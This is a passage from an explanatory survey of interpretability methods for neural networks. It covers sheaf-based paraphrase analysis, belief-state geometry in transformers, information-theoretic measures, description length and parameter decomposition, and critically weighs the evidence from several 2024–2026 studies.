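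Sampling adds noise, because a few missing points can open a hole and a few extra points can fill one. Researchers usually repeat the calculation on subsets of the points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), for example, draws 64 samples of 160 points from a set of 250. Any two such samples share about 102 points on average, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a new set of prompts would give the same result.

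The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of points. Finding connected components requires only pairwise distances, but finding loops may require considering every triangle the points form, which means 2.6 million triangles for 250 points and 85 billion for 8,000. Guérand and Nguyen reduce activations to 32 principal components before computing persistence, which would erase a loop in directions with little variance.

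### Do local data agree globally?

*Cellular sheaves* use topology for a different purpose, to test whether data that agree locally also agree as a whole. A cellular sheaf assigns a vector space to each node and each edge of a graph. For each edge, it also includes two linear maps, called restriction maps, that carry the data from the two end nodes into the edge's space. We can then compare the nodes there. For an edge e from u to v, the disagreement is

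(δx)ₑ = Fᵥxᵥ − Fᵤxᵤ

where xᵤ and xᵥ are the data at the nodes and Fᵤ and Fᵥ are the restriction maps. The operator δ is called the *coboundary*. If δx = 0, the data agree on every edge. The space of all such x is called H⁰, while H¹ measures the edge data that no choice of node data can produce.

Suppose three nodes in a ring each hold a number, and the edges require x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₃ = −x₁. Non-zero numbers can satisfy any two of these conditions, but only zeros satisfy all three, so the conflict comes from the cycle as a whole. If the third condition were x₃ = x₁, it would follow from the other two and add no constraint.

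Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, used sheaves to find which parts of an activation stay the same when one rephrases a sentence. In their graph, each node is a sentence, and its data are the activations at one layer, averaged over the sentence's tokens. Each edge joins two paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". All nodes use the same restriction map Pᵀ, which reduces an activation to 128 dimensions. With Δᵢ for the difference between the activations of pair i, they compute

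L = (1/N) Σᵢ (PᵀΔᵢ)(PᵀΔᵢ)ᵀ

and keep the 20 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, along which paraphrases differ least. They call this subspace H⁰.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows that the method involves little topology. Because P is the same for every pair, L = PᵀCP, where C, the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, is the covariance matrix of the differences within pairs. The method is therefore principal component analysis on those differences, except that it keeps the directions with the least variance.

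For example, suppose the two sentences for one fact have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and those for another have (2, 3) and (2, −3). Each sentence is closer to one about the other fact than to its own paraphrase. The sentences in each pair differ only in the second coordinate, so the method keeps the first, which separates the facts, whereas ordinary principal component analysis would keep the second.

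### How much of the gain needed a sheaf?

Grant and Wang tested whether the 20 dimensions could match a sentence to the right fact among others of the same type, using facts held out from fitting. The table gives the average accuracy over eight models.

| Representation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 64.5 |
| Activation after LEACE | 64.5 |
| H⁰ with P from principal components | 81.6 |
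| H⁰ with no P | 77.5 |
| H⁰ with a random P | 74.2 |
| 20 random dimensions | 51.2 |
| Top 20 principal components | 30.5 |

The main result is a gain of 17.1 percentage points over LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a chosen concept undetectable to linear classifiers. LEACE removed only one direction, and its accuracy matched that of the full activation to one decimal place in every model, so the gain is also an improvement over leaving the activations unchanged. A random P keeps 57% of the gain and using no P keeps 76%, so most of the gain comes from the covariance matrix.

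Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that uses labels for the facts, averaged 83.7%, slightly more than H⁰. The subspace also transfers poorly. When Grant and Wang fitted it to paraphrases from news, questions or adversarial examples, average accuracy fell to between 56% and 60%, lower than with the full activation.

Connecting all the paraphrases of a fact in a ring improved retrieval by another 6.5 points. To test whether the cycle caused this gain, Grant and Wang also tried an open path with the same number of edges. Retrieval was only 0.5 points better with the ring on average, and the difference was not significant in any model. As in the example with x₃ = x₁, closing the ring adds no new condition.

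Grant and Wang tested the causal effect of the directions that vary most between paraphrases, using individual coordinates of the residual stream in place of eigenvectors of L. Across nine models, zeroing the most variable coordinates changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing control coordinates. They acknowledge that the controls had only 13 to 53% of the total variability of the coordinates they were compared with, which accounts for part of the ratio.

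A second test removed the top 20 eigenvectors themselves. Mistral 7B's recall of facts fell from 47% to zero, while removing random subspaces with matched variance left it at 47%. This is good evidence that the model depends on these directions. But if the directions encoded only wording, removing them should have changed the phrasing and left the facts intact, so the method does not cleanly separate content from style.

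### Cycles from stacked layers

A graph of separate sentence pairs has no cycles, so its H¹ is zero. Grant and Wang create cycles by including several layers and connecting each sentence to itself in the next layer. Each pair then forms a square with its copy one layer up. This gives N(L − 1) independent cycles for N pairs and L layers, regardless of what the model computes.

Each edge has a vector computed from the model's activations. For an edge between paraphrases, the vector is the difference between their projected activations. For an edge between layers, it is the change that remains after applying the best-fitting rotation R from one layer's coordinates to the next. If node values could explain all these vectors, the vectors would add up to zero around every square. The *harmonic mass* is the share of the vectors' total squared length that no node values can explain.

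The sum around a square simplifies to D − RD, where D is the difference between the paraphrases in the lower layer. The harmonic mass therefore depends on how far R moves these differences. But R depends on the axes chosen for each layer, and principal components have no natural sign. For example, if R is the identity, the harmonic mass is zero. If we then reverse the sign of one component in the upper layer, R also reverses that component, and the harmonic mass generally becomes positive, although the model has not changed.

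Grant and Wang compared harmonic mass with fragility under steering. They added a random vector, 0.3 times as long as a typical activation, and counted how often the model still produced the correct fact.

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | Harmonic mass, 16 layers | Facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 34.3 |
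| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | – | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.079 | 0.028 | 4.2 |

With two layers, the rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90 (p = 0.014). The three models with the lowest mass are also the three most robust. This split holds for up to eight layers and for several choices of dimension, but with 16 layers Qwen2.5 has the highest mass of the five models measured.

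Six models are also too few to rule out other explanations. The three robust models all use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and the three fragile ones do not, so this design choice predicts the split equally well. Grant and Wang say they would need more architectures before using harmonic mass as a predictor. Another measure based on cycles, which compares data after carrying them around a loop, did not change significantly when they shuffled the paraphrases between facts.

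## Can the theory of hidden-state processes predict what a network represents?

*Computational mechanics*, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, lets researchers start from the process that generates the training data and calculate what shape the activations should form before they look at the network. Persistent homology, by contrast, may show that a set of activations contains a loop, but someone then has to work out what the loop means.

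### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a process that moves at random between states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows how the process works, assigns to the states after seeing the tokens so far.

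For example, suppose a process has two states. In state 1 it emits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and in state 2 these probabilities are reversed. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The observer initially gives each state a probability of 0.5, and the first token is A. The probability of being in state 1 and emitting A was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for state 2 it was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities that the process was in state 1 or state 2 when it emitted A, which are 0.9 and 0.1. The process may then have switched, so the probability that it is now in state 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

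To write this for any HMM, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief, written as a row, and **1** is a column of ones, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

If the second token is B, the belief in state 1 falls from 0.74 to 0.34. The sequence BA gives 0.66, so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as how many of each there are.

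After the first token, the belief in state 1 always lies between 0.63 and 0.78 if the latest token was A, and between 0.22 and 0.37 if it was B. Each interval splits according to the token before that, so AA leads to values between 0.76 and 0.78, and BA to values between 0.63 and 0.70. This splitting never ends, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, with gaps at every scale. Beliefs about two states lie on a line segment, those about three states in a triangle, and those about n states in a simplex with n − 1 dimensions.

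### Why a predictor might need beliefs

A network trained to predict the next token needs to track more than that token's probabilities, because contexts that give the same probabilities for the next token can give different ones for later tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that treated the two contexts as the same would give the right probabilities for the next token but the wrong ones for the token after it.

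A recurrent network carries only a fixed-size set of numbers from one token to the next, so an optimal one must keep such distinctions in those numbers. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens through attention. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the history does, and the full history trivially satisfies this definition. The theory also doesn't require a network to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts one of their test processes without a linear representation of the beliefs. Whether training produces a linear representation is therefore an empirical question.

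### A fractal in the residual stream

Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. With probability 0.85, it then emits the token that belongs to the resulting state. The team used the matrices to calculate the reachable beliefs, which form a fractal inside a triangle.

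They then trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences of these tokens. For each possible input i, they recorded the final activation aᵢ and the correct belief bᵢ, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that minimise

Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − (Waᵢ + c)‖²

A plot of Waᵢ + c reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

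Mess3 can't show whether a network stores more than it needs for the next token, because the next-token probabilities determine the belief. The same is true of the two-state example, where the probability of A is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the belief in state 1. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

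No single layer represented these beliefs well. This makes sense for the final layer, which only has to supply next-token probabilities. But a regression on the activations of all the layers recovered the beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is good evidence that the network keeps information about the more distant future. It is weaker evidence that the belief is spread over the layers in any organised way, because the combined regression had several times as many inputs as a regression on one layer.

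### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention instead handles all earlier tokens in parallel and adds their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what a belief would look like under this restriction. Let π be the belief before any tokens, b(z) the belief after seeing only token z, and T the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. At position d, the restricted belief is

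π + Σₛ (b(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π)

where the sum includes every position s up to d. Each token contributes a separate correction, which fades as the process moves on. In the two-state example, an A adds 0.24 to the belief in state 1, and each later step multiplies this correction by 0.6, the second eigenvalue of T.

| Tokens | Exact belief in state 1 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
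| AB | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| BA | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| AAAA | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The sum is roughly right for mixed sequences but overshoots for repeated tokens, and the last value isn't a valid probability. Something after attention has to correct the sum.

For Mess3, the eigenvalue is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Attention should therefore shrink by this factor with each token of distance, regardless of which tokens appear. Attention in one-layer transformers closely followed this pattern. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the formula predicts, and the MLP then warped it into the different fractal formed by the exact beliefs.

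The theory also predicted when a network would need a second attention head. If x is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head performed worse on such processes. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. I find this more convincing than the recovered fractal, because it explains how parts of the network work together as well as what information is present.

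The account is still limited to one-layer networks and one family of processes. It fits best when a state emits its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, but in the 2024 experiment a state did so 85% of the time. No formula yet describes what the MLP does.

### Too many hidden states

Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that for a board game or natural language, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a text have about a million combinations, so a belief about all of them together needs about a million dimensions. But if the properties remain independent once we know the tokens, twenty separate probabilities contain the same information. In general, when parts with n₁, …, nₖ states are independent in this way, the number of dimensions falls from n₁ × … × nₖ − 1 to (n₁ − 1) + … + (nₖ − 1).

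*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Each combination of their outputs was a single token, so the 432 tokens gave no sign that there were five parts. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, and each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The main model was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint representation, but a model with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

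The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty affects all five processes at once, so the observer's beliefs about them no longer separate exactly. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

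Some processes also have a more compact description than any HMM, with a state that resembles a quantum state instead of a list of probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks and transformers both learn such descriptions.

These results show how a network could avoid the enormous simplex, but not that the hidden variables behind real text separate so neatly. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that beliefs can still factor when two agents respond to each other's actions, but also finds that the factoring can break down if the tokens record those actions only coarsely. Text is arguably a very coarse record of the events that lead people to write it.

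### Does the network use the beliefs?

A regression can find information that a network never uses, as the random layers of Hänni and colleagues showed for ANDs. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), this is also true of arbitrarily complicated targets if there are enough dimensions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) guards against false positives by shuffling the beliefs, as Shai and colleagues did. Shuffling rules out a regression that could fit anything, but a random network would pass the same test because its activations depend on the tokens. An untrained network is therefore a better baseline, and an intervention is better still.

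Ehrlich and colleagues intervened on a transformer trained on two interacting agents. They replaced the part of the activation that represents one agent's state with the belief from a different sequence, then compared the output with the ideal prediction for the new combination. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and that prediction. This kind of steering did not work well for some other processes.

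*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on six open language models not trained on HMMs. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 HMMs, 30 of them new. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

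Those scores are less impressive than they look, because for three of the four families of HMM, probes also recovered beliefs based on the last few letters surprisingly well when the letters were independent of one another. The comparison with next-token probabilities is more informative, because in two families the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities could. The models in those families were therefore storing more than next-token probabilities.

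When Balcells and colleagues moved the activations at the last ten positions towards the beliefs from another sequence, the predictions changed to match, especially in the last third of the layers. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may have worked only through those probabilities. They also changed beliefs in directions that leave the next-token probabilities the same. Later layers retained these changes, but it is still unclear whether the changes affect predictions further ahead.

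### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody knows the process that generates natural language, so researchers have no correct belief to compare with the activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved manifolds that represent a language model's predictions, but only in numerical tasks. *Stories in Space* (2026) is closer to ordinary language. It treats reading a story as a path through beliefs about six emotions, but the transition probabilities between emotions in a story are unknown.

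One solution is to plant a known hidden variable in realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at each token. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring, and the process either stayed on the current one, with 95% probability, or moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea knew these probabilities and could compute how each direction affected the text, and so could calculate the exact belief about the current direction at every token.

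A probe on a small transformer trained only on the text recovered this belief with an R² of 0.49. It picked the right state for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the process could jump to any of the other directions, the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a small part from learning the ring.

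The ring was clearer in the average activations for the eight states. Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change of state, so traces of a previous state could not produce a ring. The best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders. The result suggests one reason why days of the week might form a circle. Jerpelea did not test whether the ring affects the model's predictions.

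In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for simplices without planting any. The method groups similar SAE features and checks whether their combined activity fills a shape such as a triangle. If the position in the triangle represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of examples, and none of the three random groups did.

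This contrast is weak because there were so few random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real ones 29% of the time. The test also favours the triangle, since it uses two numbers to describe a position in the triangle but only one for a single feature. The steering results were no clearer, because the best random group scored higher than all but one of the real groups. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them would require natural text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

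## What can information theory measure inside a network?

Information theory measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever form the two take. It seems to require less prior knowledge than the belief-state experiments, in which researchers need a known process, or at least a planted variable, to predict what a network should represent. Researchers could in principle apply it to any layer of any network, but the results depend on how finely they read the activations and how much computing power they have to do so.

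### Entropy and mutual information

An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome with probability p, so common outcomes get short codes. The *entropy* of X is the average cost:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of 3 bits. The *mutual information* between an input X and an activation T is the number of bits that seeing T saves someone who has to identify X:

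I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

where H(X | T) is the average entropy that remains after seeing T.

Most layers are deterministic, which makes the mutual information between input and activation hard to use. If X is one of eight equally likely inputs and each produces a different activation T, then T identifies X exactly and the mutual information is 3 bits, even if two activations differ only in the tenth decimal place. A layer with random weights that keeps the inputs distinct also gives 3 bits, the same as a trained one. With continuous inputs, the mutual information is usually infinite. For example, if X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and T = X, the first k binary digits of T give k bits about X, and this grows without limit as k increases.

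Researchers sort activations into bins or add noise to get a finite number that varies, but the number then depends on the bins or the noise. Suppose the eight inputs are ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75, a neuron computes tanh(wx), and the bins are 0.25 wide. With w = 1, the two largest inputs on each side share a bin, and the measured information is 2.5 bits. With w = 5, all the positive inputs fall into the top bin and all the negative ones into the bottom bin, so the measured information drops to 1 bit, even though the neuron still gives every input a different output. For a ReLU neuron, the measured information is 2 bits at both weights, because ReLU maps every negative input to zero but keeps the positive ones far enough apart to fall into separate bins.

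### The information bottleneck dispute

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input. This amounts to minimising

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much prediction is worth. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted the two quantities against each other for each layer during training. They reported a short phase in which the training error falls, followed by a much longer one in which the layers lose information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of gradient descent and argued that it helps networks generalise.

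In a 2018 critique, summarised in *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), Saxe and colleagues attributed the compression to the tanh neurons. Training tends to increase the weights, which pushes the outputs towards −1 and 1, so they start to share bins, as in the example above. Saxe and colleagues found no such compression with ReLU, but the 2022 paper reported both phases in a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

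*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) added noise to every layer to make the mutual information finite. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers. But the first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss.

With fixed noise or bins, mutual information is a geometric measure of how tightly a layer clusters its inputs. Some networks cluster them more tightly during training, but the evidence doesn't support a general law that networks first fit and then compress.

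### Information that an observer can use

Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to extract the information. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, although an opponent without the key learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction rules. With f(y | x) for the probability that rule f assigns to y after seeing x,

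H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the best the family can do without seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, let a and b be random bits and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Together, a and b determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. A linear probe on a and b can do no better than guess, so the information usable by the probe is zero. If an MLP adds a neuron that computes a AND b, then a + b − 2(a AND b) equals Y, and a linear probe can now get almost the whole bit. A deterministic layer can't add mutual information about Y that its input lacks, but it can make the information easier to use, and this is probably much of what a network does.

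For a linear family, usable information is essentially a linear probe's improvement over guessing, measured in bits, so the theory mainly clarifies what an existing tool measures. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the score for a single example can be negative, which happens when the model would have predicted better without the input.

Ordinary probes can be almost as accurate on meaningless labels or random networks as on real labels or trained networks, so Voita and Titov (2020) proposed another fix. They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block so that the next one takes fewer bits. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The probe on one layer has to guess the first 50 and then predicts the rest perfectly,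 while the probe on another layer has to guess the first 500. Both end up equally accurate, but sending the labels takes about 50 bits with the first layer and 500 with the second.

Both repairs measure what an observer could read from a layer, whether or not the network itself uses it.

### How spread out is a layer?

Other researchers measure the entropy of activations without choosing any label. Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use *matrix-based entropy*. They make the activations the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which contains all their dot products. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives numbers pᵢ that add up to one, and the entropy is

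S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Matrix-based entropy is high when a layer's activations spread evenly over many directions. Skean and colleagues relate it to performance on downstream tasks through the *effective rank*, a count of the directions that carry much of the variation.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measured this entropy in two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was high in the first layer, fell sharply, then rose to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it also started high, fell, and rose again, with its peak at layer 28.

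The entropy in such a profile can fall without any loss of information, although *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) associates higher entropy with better preservation of information. For example, four activations at (±1, ±1) have an entropy of 1 bit. If a layer stretches them to (±3, ±1), the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, but the activations still identify all four inputs. Because ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, the entropy summarizes in one number what principal component analysis computes without subtracting the mean.

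*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of each layer's activations in Llama 3.2-1B by training an autoencoder with a binary code on them. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which the layer discards or distorts information. A plateau would also appear if distant tokens had little relevance to the current one.

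### The shortest description

*Minimum description length* (MDL) turns bits into a way of choosing between explanations. The best explanation E of some data D is the one with the shortest two-part code,

L(E) + L(D | E)

where the first part describes the explanation and the second corrects its errors.

For a network that adds modulo 113, a plain list of its 12,769 answers takes 6.8 bits per answer, or about 87,000 bits. The rule "add and keep the remainder" might take 30 characters of code, or 240 bits. If the network makes 20 mistakes, correcting them all takes about 410 more bits, because each correction needs 13.6 bits to identify the input pair and 6.8 to give the answer. The rule and its corrections therefore take about 650 bits, far fewer than the list. But they describe only the answers, and omit the five waves that Nanda and colleagues' network used to compute them.

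*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) applies the minimum description length principle to activations. It treats a sparse autoencoder as a lossy compression scheme and evaluates it by the accuracy and length of its descriptions. It also requires "independent additivity", which means that one can understand each feature separately.

This changes how we should score the extra column for French legal text, which the sparsity penalty favoured although the model stored only "French" and "about law". Suppose 10% of texts are French, 10% are about law, and a feature always has the same strength when present. We encode each column separately, as on or off. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so there are no errors to correct, and the cost per text in bits is:

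| Texts that are French and about law | Two columns | Three columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no correlation) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Sending the third column also takes 32,768 bits, if it has 4,096 entries of eight bits each. The column saves that many bits only if there is a correlation, and then only after about 416,000 texts, at 0.079 bits per text. MDL therefore removes one incentive to invent features, but with enough data the shortest description under MDL can still include a column that matches nothing in the model.

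On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and Pearce found that the best features represented significant line segments. Memorising whole digits requires a very large dictionary, while using tiny fragments requires many active entries per image, so intermediate features give the shortest total description. They argue that minimum description length (MDL) may avoid some of the unwanted feature splitting caused by maximising sparsity.

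### Splitting the weights into parts

Activations are the results of a computation, so a short description of them may miss how the network computes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for a short description of the parameters instead. They write the full list of parameters as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and train the components so that each input needs only a few of them and each one is simple, with low rank and few layers.

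They tested this on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Each component pointed in almost the same direction as one column of the weight matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, but was about 11% shorter. In another toy model, 50 neurons computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), and the method found a component for each function.

The method is expensive because every component is as large as the network. It also needs to know in advance how many components an input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices:

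W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. A small network predicts each piece's *causal importance* g_c, from 0 to 1, for each input. Training then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. The output should stay the same whatever r_c is. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece should count as important only when the network needs it.

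This recovered the toy model's columns at almost exactly the right length. It also corrected an earlier result by Braun and colleagues, who had split the output matrix of the 50-neuron model into about 100 components, one per function. The new method found that the whole matrix acts as a single component of rank 50. Its developers attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of active components.

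Partial ablation rules out components that only form a lookup table. One could invent a separate component for every training example, each reproducing the right output on its own. These components would have no relation to the network's mechanisms, but they would pass a test that removes all the unimportant ones at once. They would fail if some of the unimportant ones stayed partly switched on, because those would spoil the output.

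### From toy models to language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to attention and recovered the two steps of an induction head in a toy transformer. The decomposition reproduced the model's outputs almost perfectly, but the first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original. They also decomposed GPT-2-small using just two sentences, about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts.

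Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). They trained the decomposition against both random ablations and ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. It used 9,972 pieces, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. The last column of the table shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

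| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unimportant pieces ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12 |

The pieces revealed structure that the division into heads hides. For example, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even as the number available varied from half to four times the original. By contrast, transcoders, which approximate MLPs with sparse features, used more features whenever their dictionaries grew.

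The decomposition is much less reliable when an optimiser searches for bad ablations. The KL divergence between the original and ablated output distributions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a search can exploit faint noise in unused parts. The forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

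Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a variant to larger models, but only to one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They tie every piece to a sparse feature of the activations and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's. On the Gemma matrix, a language-model judge picked out the example that didn't belong to a piece 62% of the time. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and survive independent ablation, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements were much of the reason for treating the pieces as the network's own mechanisms.

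### Is the shortest description the clearest?

A compressed file is shorter than the original text but much harder to read. People have limited computing power, so a description can contain all the information about a network and still give them little they can use. The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. "Five rotations" is a short account of modular addition only for someone familiar with trigonometry.

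Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their method shortens the list of parameters each input needs, but an explanation has to cover how those parameters interact through the neurons and attention too. They call a short list a proxy for a simple explanation, and say that the field has no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. According to a comment on the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, two mechanisms that are active on every token could also be difficult to separate, because splitting them doesn't reduce the number of pieces in use.

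The evidence that short descriptions are readable is mixed. A language model judged the pieces in the 67-million-parameter model to be about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. The test checks whether a piece responds to similar texts, which is easier than explaining what it computes. Editing the model is a more demanding test, and the team altered its emoticon predictions by changing one vector in one piece. However, listing which 205 of the 9,972 pieces matter takes about 1,400 bits for every token, and that doesn't include explaining what each piece does.

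## What does singular learning theory say about how structure forms during training?

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures how freely a network's weights can change without affecting what the network does. If a weight can move a long way, a rough value is enough, so it takes fewer bits to describe. The theory uses this measure to predict which solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer. Researchers in *developmental interpretability* track the same measure through training, hoping to see when structures such as induction heads form.

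### Why classical statistics breaks down

Classical statistics mostly assumes that a model is *regular*. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the *Fisher information matrix* is invertible. This matrix measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the predictions. Near its minimum, the loss of a regular model rises quadratically in every direction, like a bowl.

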